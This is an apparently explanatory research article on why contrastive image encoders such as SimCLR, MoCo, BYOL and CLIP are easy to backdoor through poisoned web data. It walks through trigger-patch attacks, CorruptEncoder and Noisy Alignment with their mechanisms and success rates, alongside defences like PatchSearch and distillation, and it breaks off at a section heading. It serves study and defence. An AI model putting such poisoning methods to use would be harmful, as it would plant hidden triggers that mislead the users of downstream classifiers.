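# Why augmentation-invariant contrastive learning is easy to backdoor

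## Contrastive training and backdoor poisoning

Contrastive learning trains neural networks on large collections of unlabelled images. The network receives altered copies of many images and learns to match the copies that came from the same original. In a related version, it learns to match images with their captions. Engineers then reuse the trained network for other tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories, with few or no labelled examples.

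The training images mostly come from the public web, where anyone can post. In a backdoor attack, someone exploits this by adding a small number of marked images to the training data. The trained network works normally until it is given an image with the same mark, which it misidentifies as something the attacker chose. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, reported what they took to be the first such attack on image-only training, and Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, did the same for training with captions.

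### Encoders, embeddings and one training step

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's embedding. One can picture the embedding as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Cosine similarity compares two such arrows by the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

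Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so for most purposes each image can be treated as a point on the surface of a sphere. A useful encoder puts images of the same kind of thing in the same region of that sphere.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the easiest contrastive method to follow step by step. The training program draws a batch of N images, 4,096 by default. It makes two views of each image by cropping a random patch, enlarging it, sometimes flipping it, distorting the colours and blurring the result. The encoder embeds all 2N views, and a small additional network, the projection head, reduces each embedding to 128 numbers. For each view, the program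 computes the cosine similarity to every other view in the batch. The other view from the same image is the "positive", and the remaining 2(N−1) views are "negatives". The program adjusts the network's weights to raise the similarity to the positive and lower the similarity to the negatives. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

Researchers call this task instance discrimination because each image in effect forms its own class. The images have no labels, so photographs of two different Rottweilers count as negatives for each other, just as photographs of a Rottweiler and a laptop do.

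The choice of alterations affects what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops could match views by colour and learn little about objects. When they increased colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive training aims for augmentation invariance, which means that the encoder should give nearly the same embedding to all views of an image. The encoder can disregard whatever the alterations change, but it can still use anything they leave intact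 to match views, including a mark that somebody has stamped on the picture.

### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The loss in SimCLR is a form of InfoNCE, a name that goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*; *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes it as a widely used contrastive objective. For one view with a positive at similarity $s_+$ and K negatives at similarities $s_1,\dots,s_K$, it is

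$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction, which can be read as a probability. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole expression as the log loss of a classifier that has to pick the right candidate out of K+1.

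If the positive has a similarity of 0.9, three negatives each have a similarity of 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5, the positive contributes $e^{1.8}\approx 6.05$ and each negative contributes $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$. (A real SimCLR batch has an even number of negatives, but using three keeps the sums short.) The fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 3.66) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. An encoder that gave all four candidates the same similarity would have a fraction of one quarter and a loss of 1.39.

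The loss falls from 0.47 to 0.40 if the positive rises to 1.0, or to 0.34 if all three negatives fall to −0.1 instead. If a single negative rises to 0.9, the loss nearly doubles, to 0.88. According to the gradient that Chen and colleagues give for this loss, training pulls the view towards its positive with a weight of one minus the fraction, here 0.38, and pushes it away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the denominator, here 0.13 apiece. A negative at 0.9 would have a share of 0.42 and so account for most of the push.

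Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave these two pressures names and measures. Alignment is the closeness of the two members of a positive pair. Uniformity is the even spread of all embeddings over the sphere. With f(x) for the embedding of x, scaled to length 1, they measure them by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}}\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\,e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{2}}$$

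where α and t are positive constants and a lower value is better in both cases. They proved that as the number of negatives M grows without limit, the contrastive loss, less log M, approaches the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The left-hand term reaches its minimum only when every positive pair coincides. The right-hand term reaches its minimum when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if some encoder can achieve this. No encoder can do both perfectly on a finite set of images, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Real encoders therefore fall somewhere in between. When Wang and Isola trained encoders directly on the two measures, with no other loss, the results were comparable to contrastive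 learning or better.

Neither term contains information about what the picture shows. The alignment term is equally low whether two views come close together because both contain a dog or because both contain the same printed square.

### MoCo, BYOL and CLIP

MoCo (He and colleagues) draws its negatives from a queue of embeddings from earlier batches, computed by a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the main one. BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), uses no negatives. Its network learns to predict, from one view of an image, the embedding that a slow-moving average of itself gives to another view. In principle, BYOL could satisfy its loss by giving every image the same embedding, but Grill and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments.

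CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the program computes an N×N table of cosine similarities between every image and every caption, with the true pairs on the diagonal. It computes an InfoNCE loss along each row for picking the right caption for an image, and another down each column for picking the right image for a caption, then averages the two. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each image has 32,767 wrong captions as negatives. The only image augmentation is a random crop, so the text determines which images get similar embeddings much more than the augmentation does.

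### Triggers, targets and labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a network that performs as well as any other on its user's own samples but misbehaves on inputs an attacker has chosen. This flaw is called a backdoor, and the mark that sets it off is the trigger. A trigger can be a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers less than 1% of an image of the usual size. The target concept is the class or idea to which the attacker wants marked images assigned. If it is "Rottweiler", the network should classify a pickup truck or a goose with the patch as a Rottweiler.

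Targeted poisoning is narrower than backdoor poisoning and uses no trigger. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen image without affecting any others. Carlini and Terzis studied both attacks on CLIP-style models.

Most of what researchers know about backdoors comes from supervised learning, where every training image has a label. A simple attack adds the trigger to a variety of images and labels them all as the target class. Because the trigger is the only thing the mislabelled images share, the network has to use it to fit their labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls these dirty-label attacks and contrasts them with clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

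*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) pointed out that wrong labels reveal the attack to anyone who looks through the data. Correct labels pass inspection but make the attack less effective because, the paper explained, a network that can recognise a bird by its ordinary features is likely to ignore the trigger stamped in the corner. Turner and his colleagues therefore altered the poisoned bird images so that they were hard to recognise without the trigger. Even with such refinements, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks on supervised models generally need a higher poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered) and succeed less often than attacks that use wrong labels.

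An attacker who poisons an unlabelled image set has no labels to falsify and can choose only which images to mark and what mark to use. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this poison, which consists of images alone, with supervised poison, which pairs images with a class. Attackers commonly add the trigger to genuine pictures of the target concept, because the link between the two has to come from their appearing together in the same picture.

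An attacker who poisons unlabeled images for contrastive learning has no labels to change, and so is in roughly the position of a clean-label attacker, the weaker kind in supervised learning. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduced the CTRL attack, nevertheless found contrastive and supervised learning comparably vulnerable to backdoors. CLIP differs because whoever supplies an image-caption pair also writes the caption, and so can pair a marked image with any text.

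### What the attacker controls

The attacker only supplies data. Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who posts altered images on public websites, expecting a scraping program to collect some of them. This attacker does not control training and does not need to know the network's architecture or settings. Li and colleagues also require the attacker to have a small number of images of the target class that resemble those in the training set. Attacks that require more than this are out of scope, such as BadEncoder, which requires the attacker to control the training process (*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, 2025).

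Such poisoning is plausible in practice because the collections are very large and their builders do not look through them. Kaiming He and colleagues trained MoCo on 940 million public Instagram images as well as on ImageNet. Saha and colleagues observe that checking such a set by hand would cost about as much as labelling it, which is the expense that learning without labels is supposed to avoid. Attackers also have more direct methods than posting images and hoping they are collected. Many image-text datasets circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an outsider can buy such domains and so control a modest fraction of the data that later downloaders receive.

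An attacker can plausibly poison only a small fraction of the training data. Carlini and Terzis estimated that matching the poisoning rates of earlier supervised attacks would require altering a million images in CLIP's training set. They judged this unrealistic and considered attackers who could alter between 100 and 10,000 images.

### How the damage reaches a user and how researchers measure it

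An encoder by itself classifies nothing. It produces embeddings, and someone else has to turn those into answers.

A common way to build a classifier from a pretrained encoder is the linear probe. The user keeps the encoder frozen, embeds a modest number of labelled images and fits a linear classifier, which separates the classes with flat boundaries in the embedding space. Saha and colleagues fitted theirs on 1% or 10% of the labelled images in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and made sure that none of these were poisoned. Even if every label is correct, the probe will classify a goose image containing the attacker's trigger as a Rottweiler if the encoder places it among the Rottweilers. The attacker never sees the user's data and cannot know which classes the user will care about.

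CLIP-style models also allow zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds it. The model then assigns each image to the class whose description has the embedding closest to the image's own. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. To backdoor a zero-shot classifier, an attacker has to make the embeddings of triggered images close to that of the target class's description. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could fool the zero-shot classifier without affecting a linear probe, and left the reason open.

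The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target concept. Researchers report it alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmarked images, which should barely change if the backdoor is to stay hidden. In Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning experiments, the attack targets only one image, so the success rate is instead the share of their 32 trained models that misclassify that image.

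Saha and colleagues count false positives, the test images of other classes that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target class. ImageNet-100 has 50 test images per class, so 4,950 images can become false positives for any one target, and a count of 495 corresponds to a success rate of 10%. A cleanly trained encoder using MoCo v2, a later version of MoCo, gave about 23 false positives on average, with or without the patch on the test images, but the patch still lowered its accuracy from 49.9% to 47.0%. A drop in accuracy on patched images is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A jump in false positives for one class is stronger evidence because it is hard to explain any other way.

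Carlini and Terzis also devised the backdoor z-score, a measure that uses the embeddings directly, because training dozens of CLIP models for every setting requires so much compute. It takes the average cosine similarity between pairs of triggered images, subtracts the average between pairs of clean ones (about 0.1 in their model) and scales the difference by how much the clean pairs' similarities vary. They interpret the result as a number of standard deviations, although their printed formula divides by the variance. They support the measure by showing that the chance of two images receiving the same class rises steeply with the similarity of their embeddings. But the score only measures how similar triggered images are to one another. These images could cluster tightly far from the target concept, so a high score alone does not show that the attacker got the class they wanted.

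## How matching two views of an image teaches a trigger

Saha and colleagues pasted a small coloured square at a random spot on photographs of the target concept, such as Rottweilers. They explain that this plants a backdoor because the square has a rigid appearance and looks nearly the same in both views of a poisoned image, so an encoder can easily lower its loss by learning to detect it. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, they reason, the encoder also comes to treat it as evidence of a Rottweiler. The square looks the same at test time as it did in training, so an image containing it gets a high score for "Rottweiler" even if it shows a goose.

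Saha and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis. If it is correct, training that does not pull two views of an image together should not produce the backdoor.

### Why an encoder would learn the patch

Two crops of one dog photo can look quite different, since one may show the muzzle and the other a hind leg. The trigger is a 4-by-4 grid of random colours enlarged to a 50-by-50-pixel square, about 5% of the image, and it keeps the same pattern in any crop that includes it.

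A rough calculation suggests that the square is a slightly better cue than the dog's breed for matching views of a poisoned image. In Saha and colleagues' setup, MoCo v2 compares each view with 65,536 negatives. If 0.5% of the training images carry the square, so do about 328 of those negatives. An encoder that detected only the square would narrow the candidates for a poisoned view's match from 65,537 to about 329. Guessing evenly among those gives a loss of ln 329 ≈ 5.8, against ln 65,537 ≈ 11.1 for guessing among all of them. Rottweilers make up about 1% of ImageNet-100, so an encoder that recognised only the breed would have about 656 candidates and a loss of 6.5. Real encoders cannot separate candidates this sharply, and some crops miss the square, but the square is also much simpler to detect than the breed.

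The loss alone does not determine which cue the encoder learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proved that for any single feature, some encoder that represents it and some encoder that ignores it both minimize the InfoNCE loss. Which cue the encoder learns must also depend on something else, such as how easy each feature is to learn.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured what happens when an easy feature competes with a hard one in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They overlaid each ImageNet photograph with nine copies of a handwritten digit and trained SimCLR on the resulting images. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, the encoder got better at telling digits apart and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. The performance of a supervised network trained on the same images hardly changed.

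Another experiment added a random number to each image as extra channels beside red, green and blue. The augmentations did not change these channels, so both views always had the same number. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning anything useful about the picture, on ImageNet as well as on small images. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size, or using MoCo's store of past embeddings, did not prevent this. BYOL was also affected in preliminary tests, but a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected far less. Researchers call this effect feature suppression, and *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reported that few methods specifically addressed it even then.

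The added feature in these experiments is only partly comparable to a trigger. It appeared on every image and varied from one to the next, so it helped the encoder tell all of them apart, whereas a trigger appears on one image in 200 and is the same each time. Size also matters, and here the results count against the hypothesis. When Chen, Luo and Li put two digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second to 80 by 80, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. That result suggests the encoder might learn the dog and neglect the square. The experiments show that contrastive training favours easy features that both views share, but not whether a small patch is easy enough.

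*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that a small patch alone can change how an encoder groups an image. Its method, PatchSearch, trains an encoder on the poisoned data and groups the training images by their embeddings. It then finds the region of an image that most influences which group the image falls into, pastes that region onto other images and counts how many of them move to the same group. On average, between 96.5% and 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned.

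Some of this sensitivity exists without any poison. Tejankar and colleagues scored patches from clean photographs in the same way and found that they could also move other images. They then trained with i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a random crop from one training image onto another. The total score of the clean patches fell by 71.3% for BYOL and by 45.4% for MoCo v3, a successor to MoCo v2. On poisoned data with Rottweiler as the target, i-CutMix reduced false positives from 1,412 to 268. Pasting a black box instead left 1,333, and a box of random noise left 1,480, so covering part of the picture is not enough. They believe that pasted crops force the encoder to rely on the whole image instead of small pieces, which fits the idea that the backdoor depends on a local cue.

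### Why the patch comes to stand for the target

Detecting the square helps the attacker only if the encoder places triggered images near Rottweilers rather than in a region of their own. Saha and colleagues compare the trigger to context, which the encoder learns as part of the setting in which Rottweilers occur, but they do not explain how this happens. One plausible explanation is that a poisoned Rottweiler image still looks like a Rottweiler, so the encoder places it near the unpoisoned half of the Rottweiler images. The square then becomes one of the features that place an image in that region.

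If co-occurrence with one concept ties the trigger to the target, a trigger scattered over all concepts should not be tied to any one of them. Saha and colleagues pasted the square on 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, about 6,500, chosen at random. The accuracy of MoCo v2 on patched test images fell from 46.6% to 41.7%, averaged over five triggers. They describe this fall as much smaller than that of the targeted attack. Their averages support this at 1% poisoning, where the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 15 points, but not at 0.5%, where it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, about the same as the scattered trigger, with a tenth as many poisoned images. The effects of the five triggers also varied widely when scattered. One lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points and another did not lower it at all, which neither premise explains.

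On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 finer classes, the trigger tended to shift predictions toward a whole family of classes. After Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler image, or 0.1% of the data, false positives for Rottweiler rose from 52 to 1,013. That is only about 2% of the non-target test images, but the five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds, including the Doberman. In another run, they spread the poison over ten kinds of cat, and five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by the Egyptian cat with 1,538. An encoder trained without labels has no category for "Rottweiler", so it can only associate the trigger with a region of similar-looking things.

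The target concept also doesn't have to be in the original training set. Tejankar and colleagues took 700 pictures of one dish from the food photograph dataset Food101, pasted the trigger on all of them and added them to ImageNet-100. They trained BYOL on the mixture and then fitted a food classifier to the resulting encoder. The trigger produced 3,127 false positives for that dish out of a possible 5,000, compared with 28 for a clean encoder.

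### Training with and without matched views

To test the main prediction, Saha and colleagues trained several methods on the same poisoned datasets. They drew ten pairs of target class and trigger at random, and for each pair they pasted the trigger on half of the target class's training images, about 650 images or 0.5% of ImageNet-100. The methods included MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, which all match views. MSF also pulls an image's embedding towards the nearest neighbours of the image's other view.

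Two older methods served for comparison. Jigsaw shuffles the tiles of an image and trains the network to predict their arrangement. RotNet rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Neither method trains the network to produce similar embeddings for two views of an image.

The table shows the mean number of false positives on patched test images, using a linear probe fitted on 1% of the labels. Each success rate is the poisoned encoder's count divided by the 4,950 non-target test images. The last column shows the success rates for probes fitted on 10% of the labels.

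| Method | Matches views | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder | Success rate | Success rate with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | yes | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| BYOL | yes | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| MSF | yes | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | no | 47 | 58 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| RotNet | no | 49 | 63 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The split matches the hypothesis. BYOL has the highest rate and uses no negatives, so the attack does not require pushing images apart. Clean accuracy did not fall under any of the five methods.

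The number of false positives varied widely around these averages. With BYOL, it ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682, or 74%, when it was a gas mask. MSF produced 2,520 for the ambulance but only 14 for the Rottweiler, no more than a clean encoder would. All ten triggers were rigid squares and each appeared only on its target, so both premises held in every case. The hypothesis may well describe conditions the attack needs, but it does not predict how strong the attack will be for a given target and trigger.

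A more serious problem is that Jigsaw and RotNet are poor encoders. With 1% of the labels, their probes classify only about 20% of clean images correctly, against 50% to 62% for the methods that match views. If an encoder does not group Rottweilers together, there is no Rottweiler region for a trigger to move images into. With probes fitted on 10% of the labels, clean accuracy rises to 35% for Jigsaw and 41% for RotNet, and the false positives still do not rise. This helps a little, but the extra labels improve only the probe, not the encoder, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of matching views from the effect of good features.

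With the 10% probe, poisoning lowered RotNet's accuracy on patched images from 34.6% to 26.6%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The encoder had evidently learned something about the square. A possible reason, which Saha and colleagues do not discuss, is that the attacker always pastes the square upright, so its orientation reveals the angle of rotation. Detecting the square would then help RotNet predict the angle, but associating it with dogs would not. If so, an encoder can learn to detect the trigger without acquiring the backdoor, and matching views helps it associate the trigger with the target class as well as detect it.

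### Masked autoencoders and newer encoders

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a fairer comparison because it learns good features without matching views. Its training hides 75% of each image, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing parts. Under Saha and colleagues' attack, it classified about 64% of clean images correctly, but its mean count of false positives rose only from 13 to 82, a success rate of 1.7%. The attack still had some effect, raising the count from 52 to 291 when the target was the gas mask.

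Two other differences could explain the low figure. Saha and colleagues ran MAE on ViT-B, a vision transformer, and the view-matching methods on ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. They also fine-tuned the whole MAE network on clean labelled images, because MAE did badly with a linear probe on so few labels, and this may overwrite a backdoor. The fine-tuning included CutMix, the labelled counterpart of the augmentation that suppresses patches.

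Tejankar and colleagues partly separated these factors by training MoCo v3 on the same ViT-B architecture. With a linear probe, the attack gave 1,709 false positives, or 34.5%, so using a vision transformer does not by itself protect against the attack. Fine-tuning the whole network on 1% of the labels cut the count by about 60%, to 686, or 13.9%, but the backdoor still worked. A poisoned MAE fine-tuned on the same share of labels had 98 false positives. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the MAE average covers four of the ten targets, but they differ sevenfold between encoders with the same architecture and similar fine-tuning, in the direction the hypothesis predicts. These experiments date from 2021 to 2023.

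Newer encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2025, use both kinds of training. The network learns to match, across views, the output of a slow-moving average of itself, and it also learns to fill in masked parts of the image. BYOL relies on much the same kind of matching, so on Saha and colleagues' account these encoders should be vulnerable. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests this by pretraining either encoder on poisoned data. Recent work on related encoders tends to assume a stronger attacker. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes a finished encoder to install the backdoor, and in *DSBA* (2026) the attacker directs the entire pretraining. *DEFUSE* (2026) considers attackers who only poison data, but it treats DINOv2 as a tool the defender can use. It is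 therefore still unknown whether masked prediction would weaken the backdoor in an encoder that also matches views.

### When only one view carries the trigger

A competing explanation is random cropping. Some crops of a poisoned image contain the square and others miss it. Training then pulls together the representations of a crop with the square and a crop of the dog without it, which alone might teach the encoder to associate the square with the dog.

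Saha and colleagues tested this by changing how MoCo v2 was trained. For every poisoned image, they took one view from the poisoned version and the other from the clean original, so that the square never appeared in both. The mean count of false positives fell from 461 to 52, or from 9.3% to 1.1%. If the rival explanation were right, the attack should have worked at least as well as before. Accuracy on patched images was 47.2%, about the same as for an encoder trained without the trigger.

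To check whether the encoder had simply never learned to detect the square, they added it to both views of a further 0.5% of images from random categories. The count stayed low, at 47. They concluded that their attack probably does not exploit the cases in which only one view has the trigger.

CorruptEncoder, a later attack introduced in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), relies on such cases. It cuts an object of the target class out of a photograph and places it on an unrelated background, with the trigger beside it but not touching it. A random crop then often contains only the object or only the trigger. When one view of an image contains the object and the other contains the trigger, training pulls the trigger's embedding towards the object's.

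Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96.2% with MoCo v2 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their poisoning rate was 0.5%, and they used only three pictures of the target class as source material. Saha and colleagues' older attack reached 5.5% in the same test. When the classifier used 100 other classes that the encoder had not trained on, the rates were 89.9% for Zhang's attack and 14.3% for Saha's. According to Zhang and colleagues, the older attack is weaker because both views come from the same picture of the target, so the encoder doesn't strongly link the trigger to the target.

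### What else the two views share

The control and CorruptEncoder both put the trigger in one view and the target in the other, but their results differ because of what else the views have in common. In the control, both views usually show the same dog, so the encoder can match them by the dog and ignore the square. The square is then one more random alteration, like a shift in colour, of the kind that augmentation invariance trains the encoder to ignore. In a well-divided CorruptEncoder pair, one crop shows the object, the other shows the trigger on some background, and there is nothing else to match. The loss on that pair can fall only if the encoder gives the two crops similar embeddings.

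The original attack fits the same explanation. In that attack, both views often contain the square, so an encoder that ignored it would lose a useful cue for matching them. Whether the encoder can match the views without the trigger therefore seems to matter more than how many views contain it.

This reconciliation is an inference, though published work supports parts of it. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations in an appendix. In the "sweet spot", one view contains the trigger and none of the target picture, while the other lies entirely inside the target picture. In an "information leak", both views contain parts of both, and the encoder may use whatever else they share as a shortcut and neglect the connection the attacker wants. The paper does not apply this distinction to Saha and colleagues'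 control.

They did, however, run what amounts to the reverse experiment, which they call oracle poisoning. They intervened in training to present an unrelated image with the trigger and a clean picture of the target as if they were two views of the same image. As in the control, only one view had the trigger, but now the views had no object in common. The success rate on ImageNet-100 was 97.3% with MoCo v2 and between 96.1% and 98.5% with three other methods. An attacker who controls only data cannot do this, but for testing the mechanism it is the closest available comparison to the control, which had a success rate of 1.1%. The two experiments also differ in training length and in how the paired images enter each batch, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of 96 points.

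Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely random cropping is to separate the object from the trigger in different image layouts. They report that the attack's measured success rates follow the calculated curves.

Random cropping must also have produced some pairs in Saha and colleagues' control with the square and no dog in one crop and the dog in the other. By a simple count of the possible crops, these pairs should have been at least half as common as in the original attack, yet they did not plant a backdoor. Presumably the far more numerous pairs with a dog in both crops taught the encoder to ignore the square, cancelling the effect of the pairs that separated it from the dog. An experiment that varied only how much the two views share would settle whether this explanation is right.

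### Noisy Alignment

In the oracle variant, the triggered view contains a whole unrelated picture, such as a panda. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that this matters. At test time the attacker pastes the trigger onto pictures full of other things, and a triggered panda may still look mostly like a panda to the encoder. To describe the problem, they take the embedding u of a target picture, scaled to length 1, and split the embedding v of a triggered image into two parts:

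$$v=(v^{\top}u)\,u+v_{\perp}$$

The first part lies along the target direction, and its length is α = vᵀu. The remainder, v⊥, is at right angles to it and holds whatever does not point towards the target, including the panda. The cosine similarity between the triggered image and the target picture is then

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^{2}+\lVert v_{\perp}\rVert^{2}}}$$

An attack can raise this value by lengthening the first part or by shrinking the remainder. If α is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Doubling α to 1.2 raises the similarity to 0.83, and so does halving the remainder to 0.4. Chen, Gui and colleagues call the first change alignment and the second noise compression, and they argue that earlier data-poisoning attacks used only alignment.

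α and the remainder are less separate mathematically than this suggests. Only their ratio affects the similarity, and most contrastive losses effectively fix the embedding's length at 1, so neither can change without the other. Splitting them is useful mainly because it shows that the poison has to stop the panda from affecting the embedding when the trigger is present. Measurements during training are consistent with this. As the oracle attack became effective, the embeddings of triggered images lost most of their spread perpendicular to the target.

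Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen, Gui and colleagues derived from this, works with poisoned data alone. Each poisoned image joins a photograph of the target to an unrelated photograph containing the trigger. When random cropping takes one view from each half, the encoder trains on nearly the same pair as in the oracle variant. CorruptEncoder also separates the trigger from the target, but its triggered crop contains little besides background, so the encoder is trained less to let the trigger override a competing object.

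With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment reached 84.8% on MoCo v2, compared with 55.1% for an improved version of CorruptEncoder and 50.9% for Saha and colleagues' attack. On SimSiam, which doesn't use negatives, it reached 97.1%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier attack. It reached 64.8% on SimCLR and 71.4% on BYOL, where it was only 1.2 points above Saha and colleagues' attack. Another attack, BLTO, scored higher on BYOL, at 77.6%, but Chen, Gui and colleagues discount that score because BLTO's marks move many images towards the target even in an unpoisoned encoder.

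These comparisons do not isolate the effect of noise compression, because Noisy Alignment differs from CorruptEncoder in the arrangement of the picture as well as its content. A test with captions comes closer to isolating it. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 50,000 image-caption pairs and attached captions describing the target to 250 triggered images. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when those images showed the target and every time when they showed unrelated things. With the same kind of caption in both cases, the encoder learned the trigger better when it had to disregard the rest of the picture.

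Chen, Gui and colleagues also drew their target pictures from datasets on which the encoder had not trained. With MoCo v2 and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy was 52.2% and the attack success rate was 42.9%, about half the usual figure. Poor features for the target seem to weaken the attack without stopping it, so the weak features of Jigsaw and RotNet may explain some of their apparent resistance.

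Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. At the same poisoning rate, Saha and colleagues' attack on MoCo v2 had a success rate of 9.3% in their own tests, 14.2% in those of Tejankar and colleagues, 5.5% in those of Zhang and colleagues, and 50.9% in those of Chen, Gui and colleagues. CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 96.2% in the original paper to 55.1% in the rerun, although the rerun used the improved version. The choice of targets and the preparation of the features varied.

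Chen, Gui and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data and then often declined. They suspect that the pressure towards uniformity gradually weakens the link between the trigger and the target.

### Breaking the co-occurrence

If these attacks work because one crop shows the trigger and the other the target, preventing such pairs should stop them. Chen, Gui and colleagues tried this by requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, so that both views nearly always contained parts of both halves. The success rate of Noisy Alignment fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, and was 0.9% without any random cropping.

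This is strong evidence that the attack depends on the division between crops, because the poisoned images did not change. It also raises a question about Saha and colleagues' explanation, because no backdoor formed even though both of their premises seem to hold. With such large crops, both views contain the trigger, and the trigger still appears only alongside the target.

Besides separating trigger from target, the intervention lowered clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, and to 36.1% without cropping. Views that overlap almost completely are easy to match by colour or overall layout, and an encoder that relies on those cues may learn little about either dogs or squares. This weaker learning could explain some of the fall in attack success.

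Zhang and colleagues proposed a gentler change, which takes both crops from neighbouring parts of the image so that both views tend to show the object or both tend to show the trigger. This lowered CorruptEncoder's success rate, but it too made the encoder less useful. Random cropping teaches an encoder to associate different parts of a scene, and the attack relies on this to associate the trigger with the object.

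A defender can also keep the cropping and remove the trigger from the data. When Tejankar and colleagues deleted the images PatchSearch had flagged and retrained MoCo v3, false positives fell from 1,709 to 40, close to the 27 of a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues instead trained a fresh encoder on clean images only, to imitate a backdoored one. The new encoder learned to reproduce the old one's similarities between images, but was never trained on images containing the square. With a quarter of the original data, this reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38 and clean accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a twentieth of the data, accuracy fell to 32.1%. The same method brought Noisy Alignment below 1%, again with a considerable loss of accuracy. The new encoder learned much of what the old one had learned about ordinary pictures but not the backdoor, so the link between trigger and target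 seems to have little effect on how a backdoored encoder handles clean images.

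## Which triggers survive augmentation and merge with the target

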